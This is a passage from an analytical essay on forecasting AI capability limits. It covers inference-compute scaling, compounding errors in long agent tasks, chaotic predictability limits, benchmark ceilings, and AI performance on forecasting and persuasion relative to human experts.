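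The line can't stay straight, since no score exceeds 100%. Forethought describes the full curve as S-shaped, with a nearly straight section from about 20% to 80%. A better method can move the whole curve to the left, so that each score takes less computation. It can also make the curve steeper or raise the level where it flattens, and Forethought considers these the more important kinds of progress.

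OpenAI's o3 shows why cost matters when comparing models. In late 2024 it scored far higher than o1 on ARC Prize's puzzles, but its most expensive version used more than 1,000 times as much computation as the cheapest version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Forethought estimated at the time that better algorithms and cheaper hardware were together cutting costs about fourfold a year. At that rate, costs fall tenfold in about 20 months, which would move someone with a fixed budget up one row of the table.

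### Many attempts, or one long one

The simplest way to spend more computation is to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance and a hundred give 99.4%. The chance of solving a single problem levels off quickly, but a whole benchmark's score can rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts if the problems vary enough in difficulty. Suppose the model solves 20 of the problems in about one attempt in ten, another 20 in one attempt in a hundred, another 20 in one attempt in a thousand, and so on. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve about 20 more problems. Forethought notes that repeated attempts give nearly straight lines on several benchmarks, so a straight line isn't evidence that a model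 is using its computation cleverly.

All this assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. Without a checker, a common method is to take the most frequent answer. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, report that this raised the score of Google's older Minerva model on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but that the gains ended before 100 attempts. More attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, so they don't help if that answer is wrong. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) uses repeated attempts to find unused ability. If any of a model's attempts is correct, a better checker could improve its results without changing the model.

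Mathematical research is a favourable case, because mathematicians can check proofs. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this maximum grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some δ, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Any positive δ would have refuted the conjecture, so it didn't matter that this one is tiny.

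After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the same problem with different amounts of inference compute. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) shows OpenAI's curve of success rates, in which each step doubles the number of reasoning tokens. Rybin finds that longer reasoning improves the success rate faster than many separate attempts would be expected to.

When success is rare, doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the chance of success, for instance from 1% to 1.99%. A method that beats repeated attempts has to more than double the chance, so each doubling of computation adds more percentage points than the last. Returns to computation can therefore increase for a while at the bottom of the S-curve. A gain may also be worth the most there, because one correct proof is enough to settle an open problem, while raising the success rate from 98% to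 99% would make hardly any difference.

Rybin estimates that the successful attempt used less than $100 of computation, assuming that the model's full reasoning was 20 times as long as OpenAI's 120-page summary of it. This excludes failed attempts and the other problems OpenAI tried. Even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, a proof would cost about $10,000 on average, not counting the work of recognising the 99 bad proofs.

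This calculation doesn't extend to every open problem. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro has a 0.4% chance of solving a minor open problem in one attempt. He thinks this is mostly because the model can solve a few of the problems, rather than because it has a small chance on each. If so, repeated attempts would soon solve those few and then stop producing results.

### How a score becomes value

Let V(S) be the value of a score S to the person using the system. The value of a little more computation is then

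V′(S) × dS/dC,

where V′(S) is the value of another point and dS/dC is the number of points gained per unit of computation. The second factor shrinks near the optimum. The first depends on what the answers are for, and if it grows faster than the second shrinks, each additional unit of computation is worth more than the last.

Suppose a system improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability on each item or step. Its score rises by 0.9 percentage points in every row below.

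| Use | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling 1,000 photos, each useful separately | 990 correct | 999 correct |
| A 500-step task that any error ruins | succeeds 0.7% of the time | succeeds 61% of the time |
| The same task, with a checker that catches every error so the system can repeat the step | takes about 505 steps | takes about 501 steps |
| A contest over 1,000 items against a 99% rival, where the fewest errors wins | even chances | wins over 99% of the time |

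### Long chains of steps

The 500-step task is an example of compounding errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same arithmetic makes small improvements more valuable. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task, then a task of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. The length at which the chance of success falls to one half is

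H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent with 90% reliability per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% reliability the length is about 69 steps, at 99.9% it is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. Each tenfold reduction in errors adds a tenth as much to per-step reliability as the previous one did, but makes the feasible task about ten times as long. A user who needs a 99% chance of success instead of an even one is limited to tasks about 69 times shorter.

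METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every seven months. Under the formula, that success rate requires per-step reliability of 98.9% for 64 steps, 99.5% for 128 and 99.7% for 256. Scores on a test of single steps would therefore barely rise while the length of feasible tasks doubled twice.

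Compounding makes small gains in accuracy more useful, but those gains still require more computation. If halving the error rate takes ten times as much computation per step, the feasible task becomes twice as long but takes 2 × 10 = 20 times as much computation in total.

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each five-letter word in a list a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. It didn't need to plan or to know anything beyond what it was given.

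Seven models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters first did this one word at a time, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word. By the fifteenth turn, however, even the best model had kept fewer than half of its totals correct throughout. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though most of the smaller ones had also done well on the first word.

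The researchers then measured how many words each model could handle in one turn while still getting the right total at least 80% of the time. Leading models that didn't write out their reasoning managed no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the formula, these lengths correspond to per-step reliabilities of 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%. GPT-5's task was 18 times as long as Gemini's, although its per-step reliability was less than a fifth of a percentage point higher. All these models are now old, so their scores are mainly illustrative.

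### Errors that depend on each other, and errors that agents repair

In the experiment, the models' accuracy fell as the task went on, which contradicts the formula's assumption of a constant error rate. A model that was 99% reliable at every step would have an even chance of reaching 69 steps. The models' success rate fell below one half by the fifteenth turn, which implies average reliability of no more than about 95.5%, although they were nearly perfect at the start.

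To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers and varied how many of the replacements were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models did worse at the hundredth turn than at the first, so the length of the text was part of the problem. The models also did worse as the number of wrong answers increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and they found it in larger models without reasoning too. They did not find it in reasoning models in the Qwen3 family, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

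Self-conditioning means that an agent that has made one mistake becomes more likely to make another, because it imitates its earlier mistakes. It can't cause the first mistake, so it doesn't reduce the length of task an agent can complete when a single error ruins the task. It matters in tasks where the agent could still recover from a mistake.

Errors can also do less harm than the formula predicts if they are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose a system makes errors on 0.1% of steps in nine tasks out of ten, and on 9.1% of steps in the tenth. Its average reliability is 99%, but it finishes 84% of 69-step tasks, where the formula predicts half, because most of its errors fall in tasks that would fail even with fewer errors. An average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how long a system can work, and a forecaster needs results from tasks of different lengths.

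In most practical work, an agent can also correct some of its errors. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects nine errors in ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%. Checkpoints help even more. At 99% reliability per step, an agent that can't correct its errors finishes a 690-step task about once in a thousand attempts. If a test after every 69 steps shows whether that stage succeeded, and the agent can restart a failed stage, each stage takes two attempts on average and the whole task takes about 1,380 steps.

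The checkpoints work only if the test is reliable and the agent can undo a failed stage. That is possible with code, where a programmer can restore an earlier version, but not with a sent email or a bank transfer. Asking the models in the experiment to verify their own answers didn't fully remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues stress that success at adding up numbers is necessary for long real-world tasks but far from sufficient.

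### Contests and repeated gains

In a contest, an entrant's value depends on finishing ahead of the others, however good or bad all the scores are. Jones describes a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers between 0 and 1 as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws holds the highest of all the numbers two times in three, which is close to what happened in Hex. (Jones allows that this may be a coincidence.)

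With k draws, a player's highest number averages k/(k + 1). Going from 10 draws to 20 raises it from 0.909 to 0.952, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it only from 0.9990 to 0.9995. Yet in both cases, a player that doubles its draws while its rival stays at the original number raises its chance of winning by the same amount, from one half to two thirds.

How often a small advantage decides a contest depends on how much luck affects the results. Suppose one entrant scores one point higher on average. If each entrant's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the better one wins 53% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the better one wins 76% of the time, and if it is a tenth of a point, practically always. A small improvement can therefore matter more among consistent experts than among erratic beginners.

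Repetition reduces the effect of luck too. A poker player's expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of hands, while the swings due to luck grow only with the square root of that number. A player who wins 0.05 big blinds a hand on average needs about 27,000 hands for a 95% chance of being ahead, which takes 11 days at the pace that Bowling and colleagues imagined. A player with an edge of 0.001 needs 67 million hands, which takes about 77 years. An edge ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many hands, so a real advantage can be too small to matter in the time available.

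Gains can also compound. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 6% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will be a third larger than the second after 30 years and more than two and a half times as large after a century. Gwern's claim that small advantages can have large consequences is strongest for quantities like this, which have no nearby limit. It doesn't hold for the gap between an answer and the optimum. A carrier whose routes are 2% too long can't keep cutting their length by 1% every year, although it can invest the money it saves and let that grow.

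### When more computation changes nothing, or makes things worse

When everyone improves, their relative standing may not change. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied 3.9 million tournament games between human chess players from 2015 to 2023. The share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to about 28% after it, while players' ratings hardly changed. Stronger players draw more often, and the results of players rated 2000 after the pandemic resembled those of players rated about 2144 before it.

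Ratings depend only on results against other rated players, so they don't change when all of those players improve together. Ben-Moshe and Genesove think the likely cause is Stockfish 12, a much stronger free engine, released in September 2020, that players could use to prepare. They have no data on who used it, so their evidence is mainly the timing. If they are right, players got better at chess without winning more games, and a forecaster who looked only at ratings would have missed the effect of the new engines.

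Extra computation can even reduce performance when it improves the wrong thing. Some versions of the chess engine Leela play people while a piece down. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports tests in which the engine played without its queen against a fixed opponent. With the standard search method, it won 35.25% of games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25.40% when it examined more. More search made its style more like that of the strongest ordinary engines, which is less effective for a player who starts a queen down and needs the opponent to make mistakes. A search method designed for such games won 57.81% at 800 positions per move, with about the same computation as the standard method.

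## How much room is left above human performance

Jones could measure how far each Hex program was from perfect play because an older program already played perfectly. For most tasks nobody knows what perfect performance looks like, so researchers have to estimate it before they can estimate how much room is left for improvement. The firmest estimates come from cases where researchers can use physics to show that no agent can get some of the information it would need.

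### Twelve bounces of a pinball

If an error in measuring a chaotic system's starting point has size d and grows as d × e^(λt), it reaches D, the largest error a useful prediction can tolerate, when

t = (1/λ) ln(D/d).

Measuring ten times more accurately divides d by ten, which adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to t. A second tenfold improvement is usually much harder to achieve but adds only the same amount.

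*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a game with three round disks on a frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The player tries to keep a ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces directions at least d/R radians apart. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. After travelling the distance L = 5 cm to the next disk, the balls are at least 2Ld/R = 5d apart.

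The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and a tenfold improvement in aim adds at most ln(10)/ln(5) = 1.4 bounces. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would let a player predict the ball's position to within 2 cm for about three bounces. A launcher accurate to the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would be a million times more accurate but would add only about nine more bounces, since 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m is 2.4 cm. Quantum uncertainty prevents further gains, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. No agent can therefore predict the ball's position this well for more than about twelve bounces, however much computing power it has.

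Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to them, so the ball seldom enters the chaotic part of the table. The ceiling is on how well anyone can predict the ball's path between the disks, which a good player rarely needs to do.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments that chaos will keep AI weak would apply equally well to humans, who also live in a chaotic world and still carry out plans. This is a good objection to any general conclusion about AI drawn from chaos, though it doesn't affect the twelve-bounce example.

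### Two weeks of weather

Weather forecasters can't avoid chaos, which limits how far ahead they can predict. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about 10 days, simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's past weather. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts the limit at about 15 days. Since the 10-day limit applies to the simulations and the 15-day limit to the atmosphere itself, there is room to extend forecasts by very roughly five days.

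Weather forecasts have been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. Heninger and Johnson note that the improvement looks linear, and guess that exponentially more computation has been offsetting an exponentially harder problem. The formula above would lead you to expect this.

The formula alone doesn't imply a fixed limit, since every tenfold improvement adds the same amount of time. The limit exists because small-scale errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large-scale ones. An error in a thunderstorm can double within hours, while one in a continent-sized weather system takes days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz worked out that observing ever smaller features therefore adds less and less time to a forecast. If observing features half as large adds one day, then in the standard theory of turbulence the next halving adds 0.63 days and the one after that adds 0.40. All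 the halvings together never add more than 2.7 days.

Newer weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion, and they take far less computing power to run. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running such models alongside its physics-based ones, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. These gains are in forecasts up to two weeks ahead, so they bring forecasts closer to the two-week limit without extending it.

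Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the limit in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts by GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to make the results match the weather that followed. With these starting conditions, GraphCast's forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But nobody can make the adjustment in advance, because it uses the weather being predicted. The same starting conditions helped a second model much less, reducing its errors by at most 21%, which suggests that they were partly compensating for GraphCast's own errors.

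Learned weather models may be a poor tool for finding the limit of predictability. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that one such model didn't reproduce the fast growth of very small errors. Someone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the weather has no limit of predictability. Two weeks is still the best estimate for day-to-day weather, but it is much less certain than the twelve bounces, where the geometry is simple enough to work out exactly.

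### Ceilings estimated from people's answers

Physics is little help in working out the best possible performance on tasks such as labelling photographs or diagnosing disease, so researchers estimate it from people's answers.

One way to estimate the room left on a benchmark is to count the errors in its answer key. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. On a test with that error rate, a system that answered every question correctly would score at most about 96.7%. A system would have to reproduce some of the errors to score 98%. This ceiling applies to scores, not ability, and correcting the labels would raise it.

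Another method is to see how often experts agree. Suppose two doctors give the same yes-or-no diagnosis for 80% of patients. It is tempting to take 80% as the ceiling. But if each doctor is right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8, which gives p = 0.89.

A perfect system would therefore match either doctor 89% of the time, and it would match an answer key based on the majority vote of three such doctors 96% of the time. The calculation fails if the doctors make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained from the same textbook. They would then agree more often than equally accurate doctors whose mistakes were independent, and the test would mark a better system wrong wherever it disagreed with them.

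Experts can also all miss the same information. Eye doctors can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, so their guesses would have suggested a ceiling of about 50% accuracy. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network that, given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, could tell which was which about 97% of the time.

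### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. People can certainly do better than ordinary forecasters. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged those 60 days away. The prediction concerns whether AI can do much better than the superforecasters.

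The closest test comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. In spring 2026 the two teams answered the same 99 questions, of which 63 were yes-or-no, 27 asked for a number and nine were multiple choice. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bots' score is

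100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest figures:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
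| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last interval is estimated from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. If the professionals gave the true outcome a 50% chance, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it 41%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 49.9%.

The bots made up almost the whole gap in a year and then stayed about level for two seasons. A ceiling just above human performance would produce this pattern, but so would bots that are still improving and happen to be passing the professionals now. The summer results have a margin of error of about six points, so the bots may really have been five points ahead. To detect a lead of two points, Metaculus would need about ten times as many questions.

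Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots doesn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten.

AI systems came first, second and fifth against hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to anyone, and Hindustan Times points out that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. One man in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Since a hobbyist could beat well-funded companies on that budget, there are probably still easy ways to improve AI forecasters.

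The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the other half are about data series such as share prices. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the measured one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

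Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its points are sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, have little to do with geopolitics.

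Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly repeat market prices, which ForecastBench includes in its questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked how much forecasters add to the price. ForecastBench reports scores on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In August, a forecaster who repeated the price in the question would have scored 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

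These figures also show why the ceiling is hard to locate. The market price given in each question was ten days older than the price on the due date. Dominus calculates that the older price had an average Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, where lower is better, so ten days of news improved the market's forecasts by 0.0076. On the questions they answered, the superforecasters beat the newer price by 0.0173 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220, though both figures have wide margins of error. The market price is therefore probably not the ceiling. But half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and even a perfect forecaster can add little when a question is nearly settled.

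Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. No AI system has beaten a trained team by a clear margin, and the Metaculus results are about what they would expect. But the prediction may fail within a few seasons, and anyone who had used the 2025 scores to argue that AI was far from human level would have been badly wrong. The prediction is also getting harder to test, because human forecasters now use AI in their research.

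Much of forecasting remains untested. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse about a year ago on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. To test whether AI can predict the effects of a decision, researchers are now using a strategy game that they can replay from the same point with one thing changed. Nobody has good evidence on how well AI forecasts events decades ahead. Forecasts of AI progress, at least, had plenty of room to improve, since both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

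### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's other test case was persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, with 18,978 conversations. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

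| Human persuaders | Change (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated how persuasive each person was, and even the best was four points behind the AI.

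The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This tie can't establish that the debaters' short messages were already about as persuasive as short messages can be, though they may have been. As with two tied forecasting teams, both sides could still have room to improve.

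In a further experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The prediction covers only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This experiment comes closer to that because giving costs money, but people often give to charity willingly.

The prediction is untested, but the reason behind it looks much weaker, because the best human persuaders were clearly not near the limit in text conversations. Researchers could test the prediction directly with small stakes, for example by having AI and human persuaders try to talk participants into swapping a £10 payment for a lottery ticket worth £5 on average.

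Results about opinions may not carry over to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 17,950 responses. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one trial and 19.7 points more likely in the other. Neither trial included human persuaders for comparison. The AI models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying lots of information, which seems to be what gave the AI its lead over the debaters, worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

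All these participants were paid for their attention. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside experiments, although every political campaign has access to the technology. Both sets of results may be explained by AI being very good at persuading people who will talk to it for ten minutes, and few people being willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. The most a real campaign could achieve with AI would then depend more on getting attention than on the quality of the arguments.

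### Paid work

AI is still below human level on much other work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects, and newer agents have done better.

An agent's failure on such a project can't be due to a ceiling on performance, because a professional did the same work to a higher standard with the same information. The agents therefore have room to improve at least to the human level. Even a score of 100% wouldn't show how much room is left above that level, if any, because the index counts a project that barely matches the professional's work the same as one that is far better.

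## Using limits and ceilings in a capability forecast

A forecaster usually extends a trend, and a ceiling limits how far it can go. Suppose the best score on a task is 70% and has been rising by ten points a year, but no system can exceed 85% because the remaining questions depend on information nobody has. Extending the trend gives 100% in three years, but the ceiling caps that forecast at 85%. The ceiling doesn't change next year's forecast of 80%, and it isn't a reason to think any system will reach 85%.

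Forecasters misuse limits mainly by putting the ceiling in the wrong place. For example, they may apply a worst-case theorem to ordinary inputs or assume that the best result so far is the best possible. They can also apply a correct limit to the wrong quantity. A lower bound on the length of a delivery company's routes does not limit its profits, because the company might use its routing software to win more customers.

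### When a score flattens near 100%

Suppose five successive models score 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99% on a test. Their error rates are 16%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, so each model makes half as many errors as the one before. The gains in score shrink from 8 points to 4, 2 and 1, and a graph of the scores flattens, because the test has a maximum score. The models may be improving as fast as ever. Their error rates form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where every halving covers the same distance.

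Error rates are less useful for low scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its successes, but its error rate has barely moved, from 98% to 96%. Log-odds work at both ends. If S is the score as a fraction, then

log-odds = ln(S / (1 − S)),

the logarithm of the number of successes per failure.

| Change in score | Points gained | Fall in errors | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2% | 0.71 |
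| 10% to 12% | 2 | 2% | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 11% | 0.81 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 34% | 0.71 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |

On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) blames some of his low forecasts on paying too little attention to this: doubling a score of 2% is about as big a step as doubling a score of 10%, and much bigger than adding two points to it.

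Mistakes in the answer key can make even a graph of error rates misleading. In the earlier example, a faulty key limited a perfect system to 96.7%. If a model's score on that test rises from 94.7% to 95.7%, its real errors halve, from 2% to 1%, but its apparent errors fall by only a fifth, from 5.3% to 4.3%. Plotting ln(S / (L − S)) corrects for this by replacing the 1 in the formula with L, the highest achievable score.

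Small tests also make high scores hard to compare. On a 500-question test, a model that scores 98% makes ten errors and one that scores 99% makes five, a difference that could easily be luck. If the two models' errors are independent, a test needs about 1,200 questions before a drop in the error rate from 2% to 1% stands out clearly from chance.

### Fitting an S-curve

Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to past scores and read off the level at which it flattens. The usual curve is

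S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where L is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the time of the bend, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At the bend, the score is exactly half the ceiling.

Long before the bend, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter, and the formula becomes approximately

S(t) ≈ (L × e^(−rt₀)) × e^(rt).

The data then determine r and the product in brackets, but not L by itself. A curve with twice the ceiling and a slightly later bend fits just as well. The table compares two curves that both start at 1% and nearly double each period at first.

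| Period | Score if the ceiling is 50% | Score if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 24.4% |
| 6 | 28.3% | 39.3% |
| 8 | 42.0% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 47.7% | 91.2% |

On a 300-question test, chance typically moves a score near 13% by about two points, so nobody could tell the curves apart at period 4. The lower curve's ceiling becomes visible only when the curve bends, between periods 5 and 6. Real cases are harder because the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same few points.

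Even after the bend, a fitted ceiling describes only the methods that produced the data. A new method can start a new S-curve above the old one, as happened after the rules for building tours seemed to stall about 10% above the lower bound. It is safer to get the ceiling L from another source, such as a check of the answer key or a certified bound, and fit only the curve's other two parameters.

Setting a ceiling doesn't guarantee a good forecast. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports a best score of 2% before OpenAI's o3, 24% after it and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending a straight line in log-odds from 24% through 40.7%, with the ceiling at 100%, gives 55% for September 2026. The actual figure was 94%. Starting the line from the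 earlier 2% gives 91%. Both lines use the same ceiling, so the difference comes from whether they start just before or just after o3's release.

### Turning a slower algorithm into a delay

Some limits only slow a system down. An asymptotically bounded-optimal program matches the best program if it gets a machine k times faster, so when computing gets cheaper, k turns into a waiting time. Let effective compute be the amount of useful computation a fixed budget buys, counting better algorithms as well as better hardware. If it doubles every d months, the slower program reaches any given level of performance

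log₂(k) × d months

after the best one does. Forethought's estimate from late 2024, that costs were falling about fourfold a year, corresponds to a doubling every six months. A program with k = 8 needs three doublings, so it is 3 × 6 = 18 months behind. With k = 1,000 the delay is about five years, and with k = 1 billion it is about 15.

These delays hold only while effective compute keeps doubling at that rate. They also don't measure how much the delay reduces performance. If solving a problem exactly takes twice as long for each added item, a program eight times slower than the best handles just three fewer items in the same time.

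The same conversion works for other fixed advantages. AI systems that forecast world events usually surround a language model with scaffolding, software that searches for news and combines several forecasts. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding added roughly eight points, or about nine months of progress. Astral Codex Ten used this figure to estimate that the best AI systems would score around 31 in July 2026, against 36 for top professionals. At 0.9 points a month, that five-point gap would close in about six months. But Metaculus's team of ten bots was already about level with its professionals that summer. The teams and scoring were different, so this isn't an exact test, but Astral Codex Ten had warned that the nine-month figure was out of date and probably too low.

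### Four questions about a task

Before using a limit in a forecast, it helps to ask:

1. Is the task graded or all-or-nothing?
2. Has anyone proved the limit, and for which inputs?
3. Where do people stand relative to the ceiling?
4. How does a score become value?

The answers are very different for delivery routing, geopolitical forecasting and a software project that would take a skilled person a month.

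| | Delivery routing | Geopolitical forecasting | Month-long software project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Graded | Graded | Mostly all-or-nothing |
| Proved limit | A certified bound for each set of stops | Some error is irreducible, but nobody knows how much | None that would rule out success |
| People | A solver can measure their gap | The best teams are about level with the best AI | Experts finish such projects |
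| Value | Proportional to the distance saved | Depends on the decisions that use the forecast | Comes mostly when the program works |

Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on delivery costs that rise in proportion to distance, and a solver shows that its routes are at most 3% longer than a lower bound. Reordering the stops can save at most 3/103 of the cost, or $1.46 million. A planner that gets within 1% of the same bound saves $0.97 million, and no later AI could save more than another $0.49 million by reordering stops. This forecast holds however capable AI becomes, as long as the company's deliveries stay much the same.

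The $1.46 million figure depends only on the certified bound, not on the general theory of hardness. AI systems' refutation of the exponential time hypothesis gave nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, as Fortnow pointed out on the blog Computational Complexity. Even a much faster exact algorithm would not change the figure.

**Geopolitical forecasting.** The ceiling here is unknown, and tests can obscure it. Dominus mentions a model whose forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices included in its questions, so its score may mostly measure the market's accuracy. Dominus also describes a Financial Times test in which AI matched the market's accuracy in forecasting US interest-rate decisions. The newspaper took this to mean that AI lacked the judgment to spot the market's mistakes, but the result would be the same if the market had made almost no mistakes.

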